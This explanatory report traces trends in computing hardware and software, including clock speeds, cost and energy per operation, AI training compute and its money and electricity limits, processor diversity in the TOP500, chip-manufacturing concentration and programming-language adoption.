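In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a processor designed to run at 4 gigahertz (GHz), or four billion clock ticks a second, because it produced so much heat in a small area that it needed awkward cooling. An industry roadmap had predicted that a later generation of chips would run at 10 GHz, but they ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 3.8 GHz at the end of 2004 and 6.2 GHz, in short bursts, in 2024. If clock speeds had kept rising by 40% every two years, the 2024 chip would have run at about 110 GHz.

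Manufacturers responded by putting several cores on each chip. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so two slow cores at a low voltage can do the same work as one fast core while using less energy, if a programmer can divide the work between them. Many programs do not divide well. If a tenth of a program's running time goes to steps that must run in order, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster.

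Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used industry benchmarks that run real programs and measure both how fast a processor finishes a single task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Growth in single-task speed slowed around 2005. The number of tasks completed kept growing at about its earlier pace for another ten years, as processors gained more cores, and then its growth slowed too.

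More cores did not solve the heat problem either. Even with a fixed clock speed, the power per unit of area rises by 40% each generation (last column of the table). Designers therefore have to run part of a chip slowly or leave it switched off at any moment, as "dark silicon". Markov cited a forecast that 99% of the chip would soon be dark. One way to use such a chip is to fill it with specialised circuits and run only the ones a task needs.

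### Operations per dollar

Kurzweil's claim of acceleration is about how much computing power a dollar buys. He found that this amount doubled every three years in the early twentieth century and every year by 2001. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected data on about 250 devices from the nineteenth century onwards and estimated a separate trend for each decade after 1945, which makes his study a good test of Kurzweil's claim.

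He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1, which means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds or multiplying them in 80. For later machines he linked a series of tests, from simple addition to suites of programs that play chess or simulate the weather. Linking tests can introduce errors that build up over time, so a colleague checked the index by timing a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct measure and 410 billion times as fast by the index, which is close agreement given the huge range the index covers.

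The cost of a calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Coyle and Hampton used CPU prices to extend Nordhaus's record to 2022. Nordhaus states growth rates in natural logarithms, and Coyle and Hampton use base 10. The table converts both to ordinary yearly growth in the computing a dollar buys, after inflation.

| Period | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
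| Before 1945 | Nordhaus | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | Nordhaus | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Nordhaus | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Nordhaus | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Nordhaus | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Nordhaus | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | 84% | 14 months |
| 2000–2005 | Coyle and Hampton | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | Coyle and Hampton | 23% | 3.4 years |
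| 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton | 3% | 21 years |

The growth rate did rise, but in two jumps. The first came around 1945, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators. Before that, progress was so slow that in a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. The second jump came around 1985. Between the two jumps, the estimated growth rate fell by more than half, and Nordhaus could not explain why.

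A smooth accelerating curve drawn through such data will fit the beginning and the end fairly well, which may be why Kurzweil saw a double exponential in 2001. If the growth rate had been growing exponentially, it should have been even higher after 2001, but it fell. The early data are also the least reliable, since estimates of the speed of pre-1945 machines differ by as much as a factor of three.

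Nordhaus priced whole computers, while Coyle and Hampton priced processors, which partly explains their different figures for the early 2000s. The 3% for the latest period is an average across four benchmark scores. On one of them, the speed of a single scientific calculation, the cost rose, perhaps because of demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic. Without that score, the average is about 9% a year.

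A buyer could also switch to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton's figures for these chips convert to growth in computing per dollar of 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21% a year from 2015 to 2022. An estimate for both kinds of chip combined depends on a guess about how much work moved from one to the other, and ranges from 4% to 21% a year after 2015.

In Coyle and Hampton's estimates, the growth rate for CPUs fell by more than half after 2005, and the drop is statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks. If one assumes the fastest switch to GPUs, the combined rate falls from 57% to 23% after 2005 and then barely changes, so almost the whole slowdown dates from 2005, when Dennard scaling ended. These estimates don't support the statement in their abstract that the decline in cost slowed only after the mid-2010s.

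Progress in AI chips has since been faster. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on these chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. A three-year average that depends so heavily on one new product is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, and 49% is still well below the rates of 1985 to 2006.

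### Operations per joule

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues (2011) found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that the number of calculations per joule of energy doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. The end of Dennard scaling explains much of this slowdown, because lower voltages had been an important source of the efficiency gains.

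The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved at a similar pace. By Nvidia's specifications, its V100 of 2017 performed about 0.4 trillion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI, and its Blackwell B200 of 2024 performs about 2.25 trillion. That is a doubling every 2.9 years. Efficiency matters more as computers get larger, because a company that can afford more chips may still be unable to get the electricity to run them.

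### Compute for training the largest AI models

The computing power used to train AI models on data has grown much faster than anything else in this record. Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, and that training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010.

These two rates cover different sets of models, so the higher one does not show that growth has accelerated. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth at the frontier slowed once training runs passed about 10²² operations, possibly because bigger runs needed large, dedicated clusters of chips, though its researchers were not confident in that explanation. They also left out two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, because including these unusually large runs made the earlier growth look faster and the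 later growth slower.

A training run can use more compute because its chips are faster, it lasts longer, or it uses more chips. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the improvement in AI chips at 36% a year. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest language models' training runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. The number of chips must then account for most of the rest of the fivefold growth. Because these factors multiply, comparing them fairly means counting the doublings each one contributes.

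| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.36 | 0.44 | 19% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 0.49 | 21% |
| More chips (the remainder) | 2.6 | 1.39 | 60% |
| Total | 5 | 2.32 | 100% |

The remainder also includes any other changes, such as how fully the chips were used. When Epoch AI estimated the contributions directly, the number of chips accounted for about 40% of growth among the ten largest models of their time and 48% among the top five. Longer runs have contributed about a third since 2018, which leaves between a fifth and just over a quarter for better chips. In all these estimates, hardware improvement, the part that resembles Moore's law, explains only a small share of the growth.

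The clusters used to train AI have also become much larger. In *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Rahman compares a Google system trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the largest known AI data centre by late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. These figures show how much capacity is available at one site, not how much any model has used, because a company need not devote a whole data centre to one training run.

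Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in compute. If a run takes too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish with a better model. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach the practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, down from 5, unless developers added chips even faster.

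They would be competing for a supply that grows more slowly. The computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If capacity keeps growing at that rate, the largest training run now uses 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, runs stay the same length, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run would need all of it after about six years.

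#### The limits set by money

About three-quarters of the growth, counted in doublings, has come from higher spending. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured fivefold.

Budgets cannot keep growing at that rate. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $525 billion in five years and more than $22 trillion in eight, over two-thirds of what the US economy produces in a year. Growth in training compute must therefore slow, even if chips keep improving by 49% a year. If spending levelled off, that improvement alone would increase training compute about 54-fold over ten years, compared with nearly ten-million-fold at the present rate.

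Higher revenue could delay the slowdown, since a company that earns more from its models can afford to train larger ones. These figures also leave out better training methods, which get more out of the same compute.

#### The limits set by electricity

Excluding growth from longer training times, the computing speed used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If operations per joule improve by 27% a year, as they did between the V100 and the B200, the power needed grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Today's largest data centres use close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Starting from one gigawatt, the largest runs would need 22 gigawatts in three years and about 170 in five, which is more than a third of average US electricity consumption.

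Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but they also need power stations and transmission lines. Markov warned in 2014 that data centres could not keep doubling their power consumption every year, because power plants take time to build. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that current trends can continue through 2030. Four more years at the present rate would multiply training compute by 625, so it could still increase greatly before limits on money and electricity stop this kind of growth.

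### How close are the physical limits?

The highest limit on computing speed comes from quantum mechanics. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd (2000) used a theorem that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a constant of nature. If a computer could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter, given by E = mc², it would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A B200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵, so closing the gap would take more than 230 years at one doubling every two years. But Lloyd's computer would be plasma at about a billion degrees, so engineers will reach other limits long before this one.

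Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this minimum is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Markov reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. A B200 chip uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 160 million times the minimum for one bit. But one operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 160,000 times the minimum energy. If energy efficiency doubled every 2.9 years, chips would reach the limit in about 50 years.

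In principle, a computer can avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing information, so that every step is reversible. Markov describes experimental superconducting circuits, cooled to four degrees above absolute zero, that use less energy than the limit otherwise allows, but they do not appear to work at large sizes. Reversible computing would save little energy in ordinary chips, since 30% to 60% of their energy goes into moving signals along wires.

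The limit on density is closer. Markov estimates that, because of the size of atoms, even a radically new kind of device could not be packed more tightly than one per nanometre. In a single flat layer, that allows about a trillion devices per square millimetre. Rubin has roughly 210 million, about 5,000 times fewer. That leaves room for 12 more doublings, or about 30 years at the pace since 2000. Engineers can stack several layers, as Kurzweil expected, but all the layers must shed their heat through the same surface.

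Voltage has less room to fall. Markov puts the minimum supply voltage at about 0.2 volts, a fifth of what was normal when he wrote. Since switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, reaching that minimum would cut the energy 25-fold. With other savings included, very-low-voltage circuits may use up to 100 times less energy, but they run more slowly.

Markov warns against accepting every stated limit. A standard formula from optics suggests that the lasers used in chip factories, which have a wavelength of 193 nanometres, cannot print anything smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers used them for the 14-nanometre generation of chips by distorting the pattern the light passed through, so that the blurred image came out right. They have found no comparable trick for supply voltage, and since 2004 they have had to increase computing power mainly by adding cores and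 chips and using more electricity.

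## Are computer processors becoming more alike or more different?

Processors are becoming more alike by some measures and more different by others. Their designs have become more varied since the mid-2000s, when general-purpose chips stopped getting much faster. But manufacturing has become more concentrated. In the early 2000s, 25 companies made the most advanced chips, and now three do. AI chips from rival companies also resemble one another in that they are all best at multiplying large tables of numbers.

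### From rewired machines to standard CPUs

ENIAC, a computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army in 1946, could in theory carry out any calculation, but it mostly computed artillery tables, and its operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different job. In 1945 von Neumann had described a design that keeps the program in memory along with the data. A computer built this way can switch jobs by loading another program, without being rewired. Nearly every general-purpose processor still uses this design.

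One chip could now do many jobs, so many kinds of buyers shared the cost of improving it. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, call the CPU a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses and whose sales pay for decades of improvement. Military and space programmes paid for the early chips. Better chips attracted businesses and then households, whose purchases paid for further improvements. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in a decade.

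Most companies that built specialized machines in those years failed. One example in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the Connection Machine of 1985, a computer with many processors working in parallel. Its maker went bankrupt when money from DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran out. A new chip takes two to three years to develop. In the best years CPUs improved by 48% a year, so they became two to three times better before a rival was ready.

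GPUs survived because video games gave them a mass market. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison, a typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but performs about 100 times as many calculations per clock cycle. It is slower than a CPU, though, when each step depends on the one before. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs also suited neural networks. Google then designed a chip specifically for neural networks, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it disclosed in 2016. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Huawei have since designed their own AI chips.

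### Do such swings recur?

In 1987 Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer at Hitachi, noticed that the chip industry had switched between standard and custom products about every ten years. *Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (Makimoto, 2013) extended the pattern to 2027.

| Decade | Direction | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and electronic watches |
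| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | Chips designed for one application |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that customers program after manufacture |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Apple's processors for the iPhone and iPad |
| 2017–2027 (forecast) | Standard | Flexible chips that combine many functions |

He attributes this to customers wanting incompatible things. A custom chip is faster, uses less power and costs less per unit, but a standard chip has lower upfront costs, reaches the market sooner and adapts to new uses. Better design tools push the industry towards custom chips until the delays and design costs become too great, and then it moves back towards standard ones.

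The forecast for the current decade looks poor. Makimoto expected chips to become too complex for custom design to be worthwhile in many applications, but during this decade cloud companies began designing AI chips and Apple began designing the main processors of its laptops. The dominance of the GPU in AI could still support the forecast, since the GPU is a flexible standard product, but if both readings fit, the wave does not predict very much. Makimoto described programmable chips as "standardized in manufacturing but customized in applications", so they could also count as either standard or custom. The wave also follows what was new in each decade, which may differ from what most people were using. For example, Intel's standard processors spread through the personal computer market during the "custom" decade of 1987 to 1997.

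An older claim about individual machines is called the *wheel of reincarnation*, a phrase that the Jargon File, a programmers' glossary, traces to a 1968 paper by T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland on display circuits. Early computers drew a picture one point at a time, and the screen went dark whenever the computer did other work. Engineers therefore added a circuit that read a list of points from memory and kept redrawing them. Then they let it jump between lists, so that a program could change part of a picture or reuse one list to draw the letter A in several places. Next they added arithmetic for drawing lines and the ability to choose between steps. By then the display circuit was a general-purpose computer that would itself benefit from a simple display circuit.

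In the Jargon File's version, somebody eventually notices that running two unequal processors is inefficient and moves the work back into the CPU. This happened to floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large numbers. Intel sold a separate chip for it in 1980 and built the function into its CPU in 1989.

GPUs have been through much of the cycle. They began with fixed circuits for drawing and later became programmable. In 2007 Nvidia released software for running general calculations on its GPUs, and ten years later it added special circuits for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks use. Some recent designs also recombine the CPU and GPU. AMD's MI300A, used in the American supercomputer El Capitan, has both kinds of cores in one package. It contains more kinds of circuits than either of the chips it replaces, so combining processors need not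 reduce variety.

In *The General Purpose Pendulum*, Loukides (2022) sees a single swing towards general-purpose machines that has lasted about 70 years. Personal computers replaced dedicated word processors and then CD players, and phones became cameras, radios, televisions and game consoles. He thought custom AI chips might be the start of a swing back.

Loukides and Makimoto disagree partly because one counts devices and the other counts chips, and devices can converge while the circuits inside them diversify. A phone, for example, replaces several single-purpose gadgets, but much of the circuitry on its main chip is specialised to save battery power.

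### When does a special chip pay?

Thompson and Spanuth offer a model to explain the shift away from CPUs. In it, a buyer compares a specialized chip, whose speed stays fixed until the buyer replaces it, with a series of CPUs that keep improving. The specialized chip is faster at first but costs more because fewer customers share the cost of designing it. In 2018, designing one cost about $80 million with the newest manufacturing technology and $30 million with an older generation.

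Let T be the number of years of CPU purchases that the special chip's price would cover. Suppose CPUs start at speed 1 and improve at rate r per year, while the special chip has a constant speed S. Over T years, the special chip does S × T units of work and the CPUs do ((1 + r)^T − 1)/ln(1 + r). The special chip is the better buy if its total is larger.

The special chip is clearly the better choice if T is short, but the improving CPUs overtake it if T is too long. The break-even T therefore sets the highest price a buyer should pay, and selling more chips lowers the price by spreading the design cost. The table combines Thompson and Spanuth's sales figures with the break-even times from this formula and an illustrative design cost of $30 million.

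| Initial speed-up | CPU improvement per year | Break-even time | Chips needed | Design cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 48% | 3.2 years | about 1,000,000 | $30 |
| 2-fold | 8% | 16.3 years | 81,000 | $370 |
| 100-fold | 48% | 16.5 years | about 83,000 | $360 |
| 100-fold | 8% | 84 years | 15,000 | $2,000 |

CPUs improved by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, a rate at which they only double in a decade. At the earlier rate of 48%, they improve 50-fold. The slowdown cut the number of chips that had to be sold to break even by a factor of 12 for a twofold speed-up and by a factor of more than 5 for a hundredfold one. A chip with a twofold advantage in the slow years needed about as many sales as one with a hundredfold advantage in the fast years, because their break-even times were almost the same.

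Nobody will use a chip for 84 years. The model also assumes that the job stays the same, but methods in fields like AI change quickly. Hooker reports that designing a chip for a particular use makes economic sense only if that use lasts more than three years. The cost of rewriting software also makes specialized chips less attractive.

*Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016), a report from a workshop on the future of computer design, noted that specialised hardware can use up to 10,000 times less energy per operation than software on a general-purpose chip. A CPU spends much of its energy fetching and interpreting instructions, and a fixed circuit avoids most of that work. But the report also noted that specialised hardware had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets, such as video games and mobile video. Ceze, Hill and Wenisch wanted hardware to become as cheap and easy to design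 as software, but Loukides wrote six years later that this still had not happened for chips.

By the same model, GPUs now have the advantage over narrower AI chips. AI chips' performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, almost exactly the rate of CPUs in their best years. If that rate lasts, a chip that runs one kind of AI model twice as fast as a GPU again needs sales of roughly a million, even at 2018 design costs. Google or Amazon might use that many in its own data centres, but few start-ups could sell them. So the end of rapid CPU improvement may have moved AI from one standard processor to another, rather than splitting it among dozens.

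### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth expected the shift to divide computing into a "fast lane" of applications that move to specialized chips and a "slow lane" of those that stay on CPUs. A calculation suits specialized hardware if it splits into many parallel parts, follows a predictable pattern, needs few memory accesses and works with numbers that have few digits.

A chip can keep thousands of arithmetic circuits busy during matrix multiplication without waiting for memory, because it performs many operations for each number it moves. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the usual method takes about two billion additions and multiplications. The chip has to read only two million numbers and write one million, so it performs about 670 operations per number moved. Neural networks also tolerate low-precision numbers, which need smaller circuits.

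Databases are a bad fit for specialised chips because they look up scattered records and do little arithmetic on each. Some users will miss out for economic reasons. A scientist with a rare calculation cannot buy 15,000 chips, and thousands of small users with the same need would struggle to organise a joint order. Cloud companies can help by paying for a specialised chip and renting it out.

CPU improvement may also slow further. If new CPUs are barely better, people replace their computers less often, which leaves less money for improving CPUs. Intel's chief executive reported in 2016 that customers were replacing PCs every five to six years instead of every four.

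Supercomputers show both trends. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest known machines, publishes results for three tests. In the main test, machines solve a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers, mostly by matrix multiplication. In the second, they solve the same kind of problem using shorter numbers where possible. In the third, they spend most of their time moving data to and from memory. The table, from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June, gives speeds in petaflops, or million billion operations a second.

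| System | Processors | Main test | Shorter numbers | Memory-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | CPUs only | 2,198 | 7,923 | 22.0 |
| El Capitan, US | AMD CPUs and GPUs | 1,809 | 16,700 | 17.4 |
| Fugaku, Japan | CPUs only | 442 | 2,000 | 16.0 |
| CHIE-4, Japan | Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs | 135 | 3,300 | 3.8 |

LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on the main test but only 2.4 times as fast when the test uses shorter numbers, because CHIE-4's GPUs have circuits designed for shorter numbers. On the memory-heavy test, LineShine and El Capitan reach about 1% of their speed on the main test, because memory speed limits these calculations and adding arithmetic circuits does little to help. Fugaku, which ranks ninth on the main test, ranks third on this one.

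Programmers can sometimes speed up calculations by using shorter numbers. The test with shorter numbers reaches the same accuracy as the 64-bit version because the program first finds a rough answer and then corrects it. Scientists can use this method to benefit from chips that companies developed for AI.

### How varied are processors in 2026?

An accelerator is a specialised processor, usually a GPU, that works alongside a CPU. In 2018, for the first time, the new machines in the TOP500 got more of their performance from specialised processors than from CPUs. Machines with accelerators made up 51% of the list in November 2025 and 55% in June 2026. The share reached 58.2% (291 machines) in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

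Counting machines understates the shift toward accelerators, because machines that have them tend to be faster. The Next Platform (2025) found that CPU-only machines made up 24.4% of the new systems in November 2025 but only 9.4% of those systems' combined peak computing capacity.

LineShine is a large exception. It has no accelerators, yet it entered the list at number one in June 2026 and provides 11% of the total performance of all 500 machines in the November ranking. Its processors have 304 cores running at 1.55 GHz and get their speed from many slow cores, much as a GPU does. LineShine performs 52 billion operations a second per watt on the main test, 15% fewer than El Capitan. A CPU designed this way can therefore come close to a GPU's efficiency in 64-bit arithmetic.

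IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) described the June top ten as having an "unusually high degree of architectural diversity". Four of the ten use AMD accelerators, three use Nvidia's, one uses Intel's, and two, LineShine and Fugaku, use none. The same ten machines held their places in November.

They also differ in their instruction sets, the lists of basic commands that processors can carry out. A program translated for one instruction set will not normally run on a processor that uses another. The CPUs in six of the top ten use x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD, and those in the other four use Arm, which is standard in phones.

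The full TOP500 list is much more uniform. In November 2026 Intel supplied the CPUs for 50.4% of the machines and AMD for 39.8%, according to the Russian-language ServerNews report *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*. At least 90% therefore used x86, down from nearly 93% a year earlier. The effective number of CPU makers, which weights makers by their share of machines and counts all those besides Intel and AMD as one, rose from about 2.2 to 2.4. The list is diversifying, but from a very concentrated start. In the 1990s powerful computers used several other instruction sets, including Alpha, MIPS and SPARC, which have since almost disappeared from such machines.

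Accelerators also come mostly from a few companies. Of the 276 TOP500 machines that had them in June 2026, 169 used one of two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper or Ampere, and 32 used AMD's Instinct chips. Nvidia's share was at least 61%, since this count excludes its older and newer models. Nvidia's claim that its technology runs 81% of the TOP500 must include machines that use only its networking equipment, because just 55% had an accelerator.

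Politics makes processors more varied, an effect that a model of buyers' costs leaves out. US export controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy domestic chips even when foreign ones are better value. One of the few new machines on the November list, owned by China Telecom, uses CPUs from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese companies.

However, the TOP500 is a poor sample of AI hardware. The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest since the ranking began, because AI data centres were taking so much of the supply. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes an estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the biggest buyers design their own AI chips, so Nvidia's share of supercomputers doesn't measure its share of AI hardware.

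### Will one company make all the most advanced chips?

A factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion in 2017, according to an industry estimate that Thompson and Spanuth cite. Including the cost of developing the manufacturing process, the cost of such factories had been rising 13% a year, while chip sales grew by only 5%. Companies without enough customers stopped building them, and the number with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016: Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies.

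The average survivor's market share grew by 14% a year, which together with the growing market was enough to pay for the more expensive factories. But a company can gain market share only while it has competitors to take customers from. At the same rate, four manufacturers would become one in about 11 years. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that the trend would leave a single manufacturer between 2026 and 2032, depending on market growth. By then, the yearly cost of building one new factory for each generation would equal the entire industry's revenue.

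They offered this as proof that the trend could not continue, but they expected manufacturers to keep releasing new generations at a much slower pace.

So far there is no monopoly. GlobalFoundries gave up on the newest generation in 2018, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel all began producing chips of roughly the 2-nanometre generation in 2025. Factory costs kept rising. TSMC announced a $19.5 billion factory for 2022, well above the $13 billion that 13% annual growth would have implied. But the industry's revenue also grew faster than expected, by nearly 10% a year, from $343 billion in 2016 to almost $800 billion in 2025. AI accounts for much of the recent increase. Demand for specialised chips has therefore helped pay for factories that also make CPUs, a benefit that Thompson and Spanuth's account of a weakening cycle largely leaves out.

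Even so, designers of AI chips have less choice than the figure of three manufacturers suggests. TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so one company makes most of the AI chips in use. All three manufacturers also buy the machines that print the finest patterns from one Dutch company, ASML.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

In 2007, Nvidia released software called CUDA, which programmers have since used to write large collections of ready-made routines for AI, physics and other fields. These routines run on Nvidia's GPUs, and using them on a rival's chip usually means translating or rewriting them.

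Suppose switching to a rival chip would cut a company's hardware costs by a tenth, but moving the company's software would cost $5 million. A company that spends $10 million a year on hardware would need five years to recover the money, by which time both chips would be obsolete. A company that spends $10 billion a year would recover it in less than two days. CUDA is therefore a much weaker barrier for the largest buyers, which are also the ones that can afford to design their own chips.

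Many AI developers now write their programs in frameworks such as PyTorch, which translate the same code for different chips. Ordinary neural networks are therefore easier to move between chips than programs with unusual steps, which may rely on hand-written routines. Hooker points out that such routines often run much less efficiently on hardware they were not tuned for. CUDA has therefore probably done more to keep specialised research on Nvidia's chips than to keep the largest commercial models there.

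### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. CPUs were bad at matrix multiplication because they had to pass data through a narrow channel to memory. Many of the specialized AI machines of the time were designed for programs that reasoned with logical rules, then the more popular approach.

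GPUs changed this by accident. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This is good evidence that the type of chip matters, but it does not show that the wrong chips caused the whole delay. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a parallel chip made in 2012 would have had about 3,000 times as many transistors as one made in 1989. Researchers in 1989 also had far fewer digital images to train on. Neural networks might have succeeded some years earlier with better-suited chips, but probably not in 1989.

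Hooker worries that specialised chips speed up progress on the ideas that suit them and leave other ideas further behind. She cites capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs, which are tuned for matrix multiplication. She acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply have been a worse idea.

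*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Chips optimised for the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, might hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one piece at a time. But Google and the start-up Inception Labs both presented text-diffusion models in 2025 that ran on existing AI chips. Like transformers, these models rely heavily on matrix multiplication, so current hardware can support more alternatives than its focus on that one operation might suggest.

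### How variety and concentration fit together

Chip designs have multiplied partly because manufacturing is concentrated. TSMC makes chips for other companies, so Google or Amazon can design one without spending $20 billion on a factory. If every designer needed its own factory, there would probably be far fewer designs. But this concentration also means that an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could halt production of most of these designs at once.

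Processors have clearly diversified through accelerators, which now come in more designs and are used in a larger share of supercomputers. CPU instruction sets vary less than they did in the 1990s, though x86's share has recently fallen slightly. Leading-edge manufacturing has converged the most. The calculations that chips perform have also converged, because so much of the demand for new chips comes from neural networks. A developer can move a model from an Nvidia GPU to a Google TPU because both chips multiply matrices, so the growing variety of AI chips is weak evidence that AI is splitting into separate technologies.

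## What does the history of programming languages and software show?

People have created thousands of programming languages but write most programs in a handful of them. The surviving languages have also grown more alike, because designers borrow features from one another. Programming languages, like processors, have therefore both converged and diversified. A minority of algorithms have sped up far more than hardware has, while about half have barely sped up at all.

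### How many languages exist

The number of programming languages depends mostly on what one counts as a language. Jean Sammet, who helped develop the business language COBOL, was tracking about 165 languages in 1971, according to the online database PLDB. HOPL's *Online Historical Encyclopaedia of Programming Languages* lists 8,945.

This growth is weaker evidence of diversification than it looks. *The next 7000 programming languages*, by Chatley, Donaldson and Mycroft, cites a 1965 prospectus that counted 1,700 "special programming languages", ten times Sammet's figure six years later. HOPL's catalogue also starts in the eighteenth century and keeps languages nobody uses any more, so its total can hardly fall.

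PLDB estimates that 500 to 2,000 general-purpose languages are active, and 5,000 to 25,000 computer languages of all kinds. Chatley and colleagues think the total must run to six digits if it includes every notation proposed in a research paper. But they also cite a 2010 survey that found only 56 languages in use on GitHub, where programmers share code, or discussed on the question site Stack Overflow. That survey missed most of companies' private code.

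### How many languages people use

*Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, by Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013), is the most detailed study of which languages programmers choose. They collected descriptions of 213,471 projects from 2000 to 2010 on SourceForge, then the main site for open-source software (software that anyone may read and reuse). They checked some results against a database of 590,000 projects. They also surveyed programmers, including 1,679 who mostly arrived through links on technology sites such as Slashdot.

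Six languages accounted for 75% of the SourceForge projects, and 20 accounted for 95%. Averaged across project types, Java had about 21%, C++ 17%, C 14%, PHP 12%, and Python and C# 6% each. SourceForge listed 100 languages, but the effective number was between eight and nine, using the same weighted measure as for market shares.

SourceForge's fixed list hid some of the rarer languages. In the Slashdot survey, where people could name any language, languages named only once accounted for 6% of projects. One respondent used a language that controls objects in the virtual world Second Life.

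Rare languages were used mostly in a few fields, and even there they were seldom the most popular. Java's share was between 10% and 30% in most types of project, while the logic language Prolog was almost absent from most types and relatively common in a few. There were exceptions, such as C, which was more common than C++ in compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) despite being less popular overall.

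The survey also asked why people had picked the language for their latest project. More than 60% gave medium or strong weight to the available open-source libraries (collections of ready-made code). Existing code and the experience of the programmer or team also ranked near the top. Only 25% gave that much weight to the language's simplicity. A popular language therefore has an advantage that doesn't come from its design, since more users write more libraries, and the libraries attract more users.

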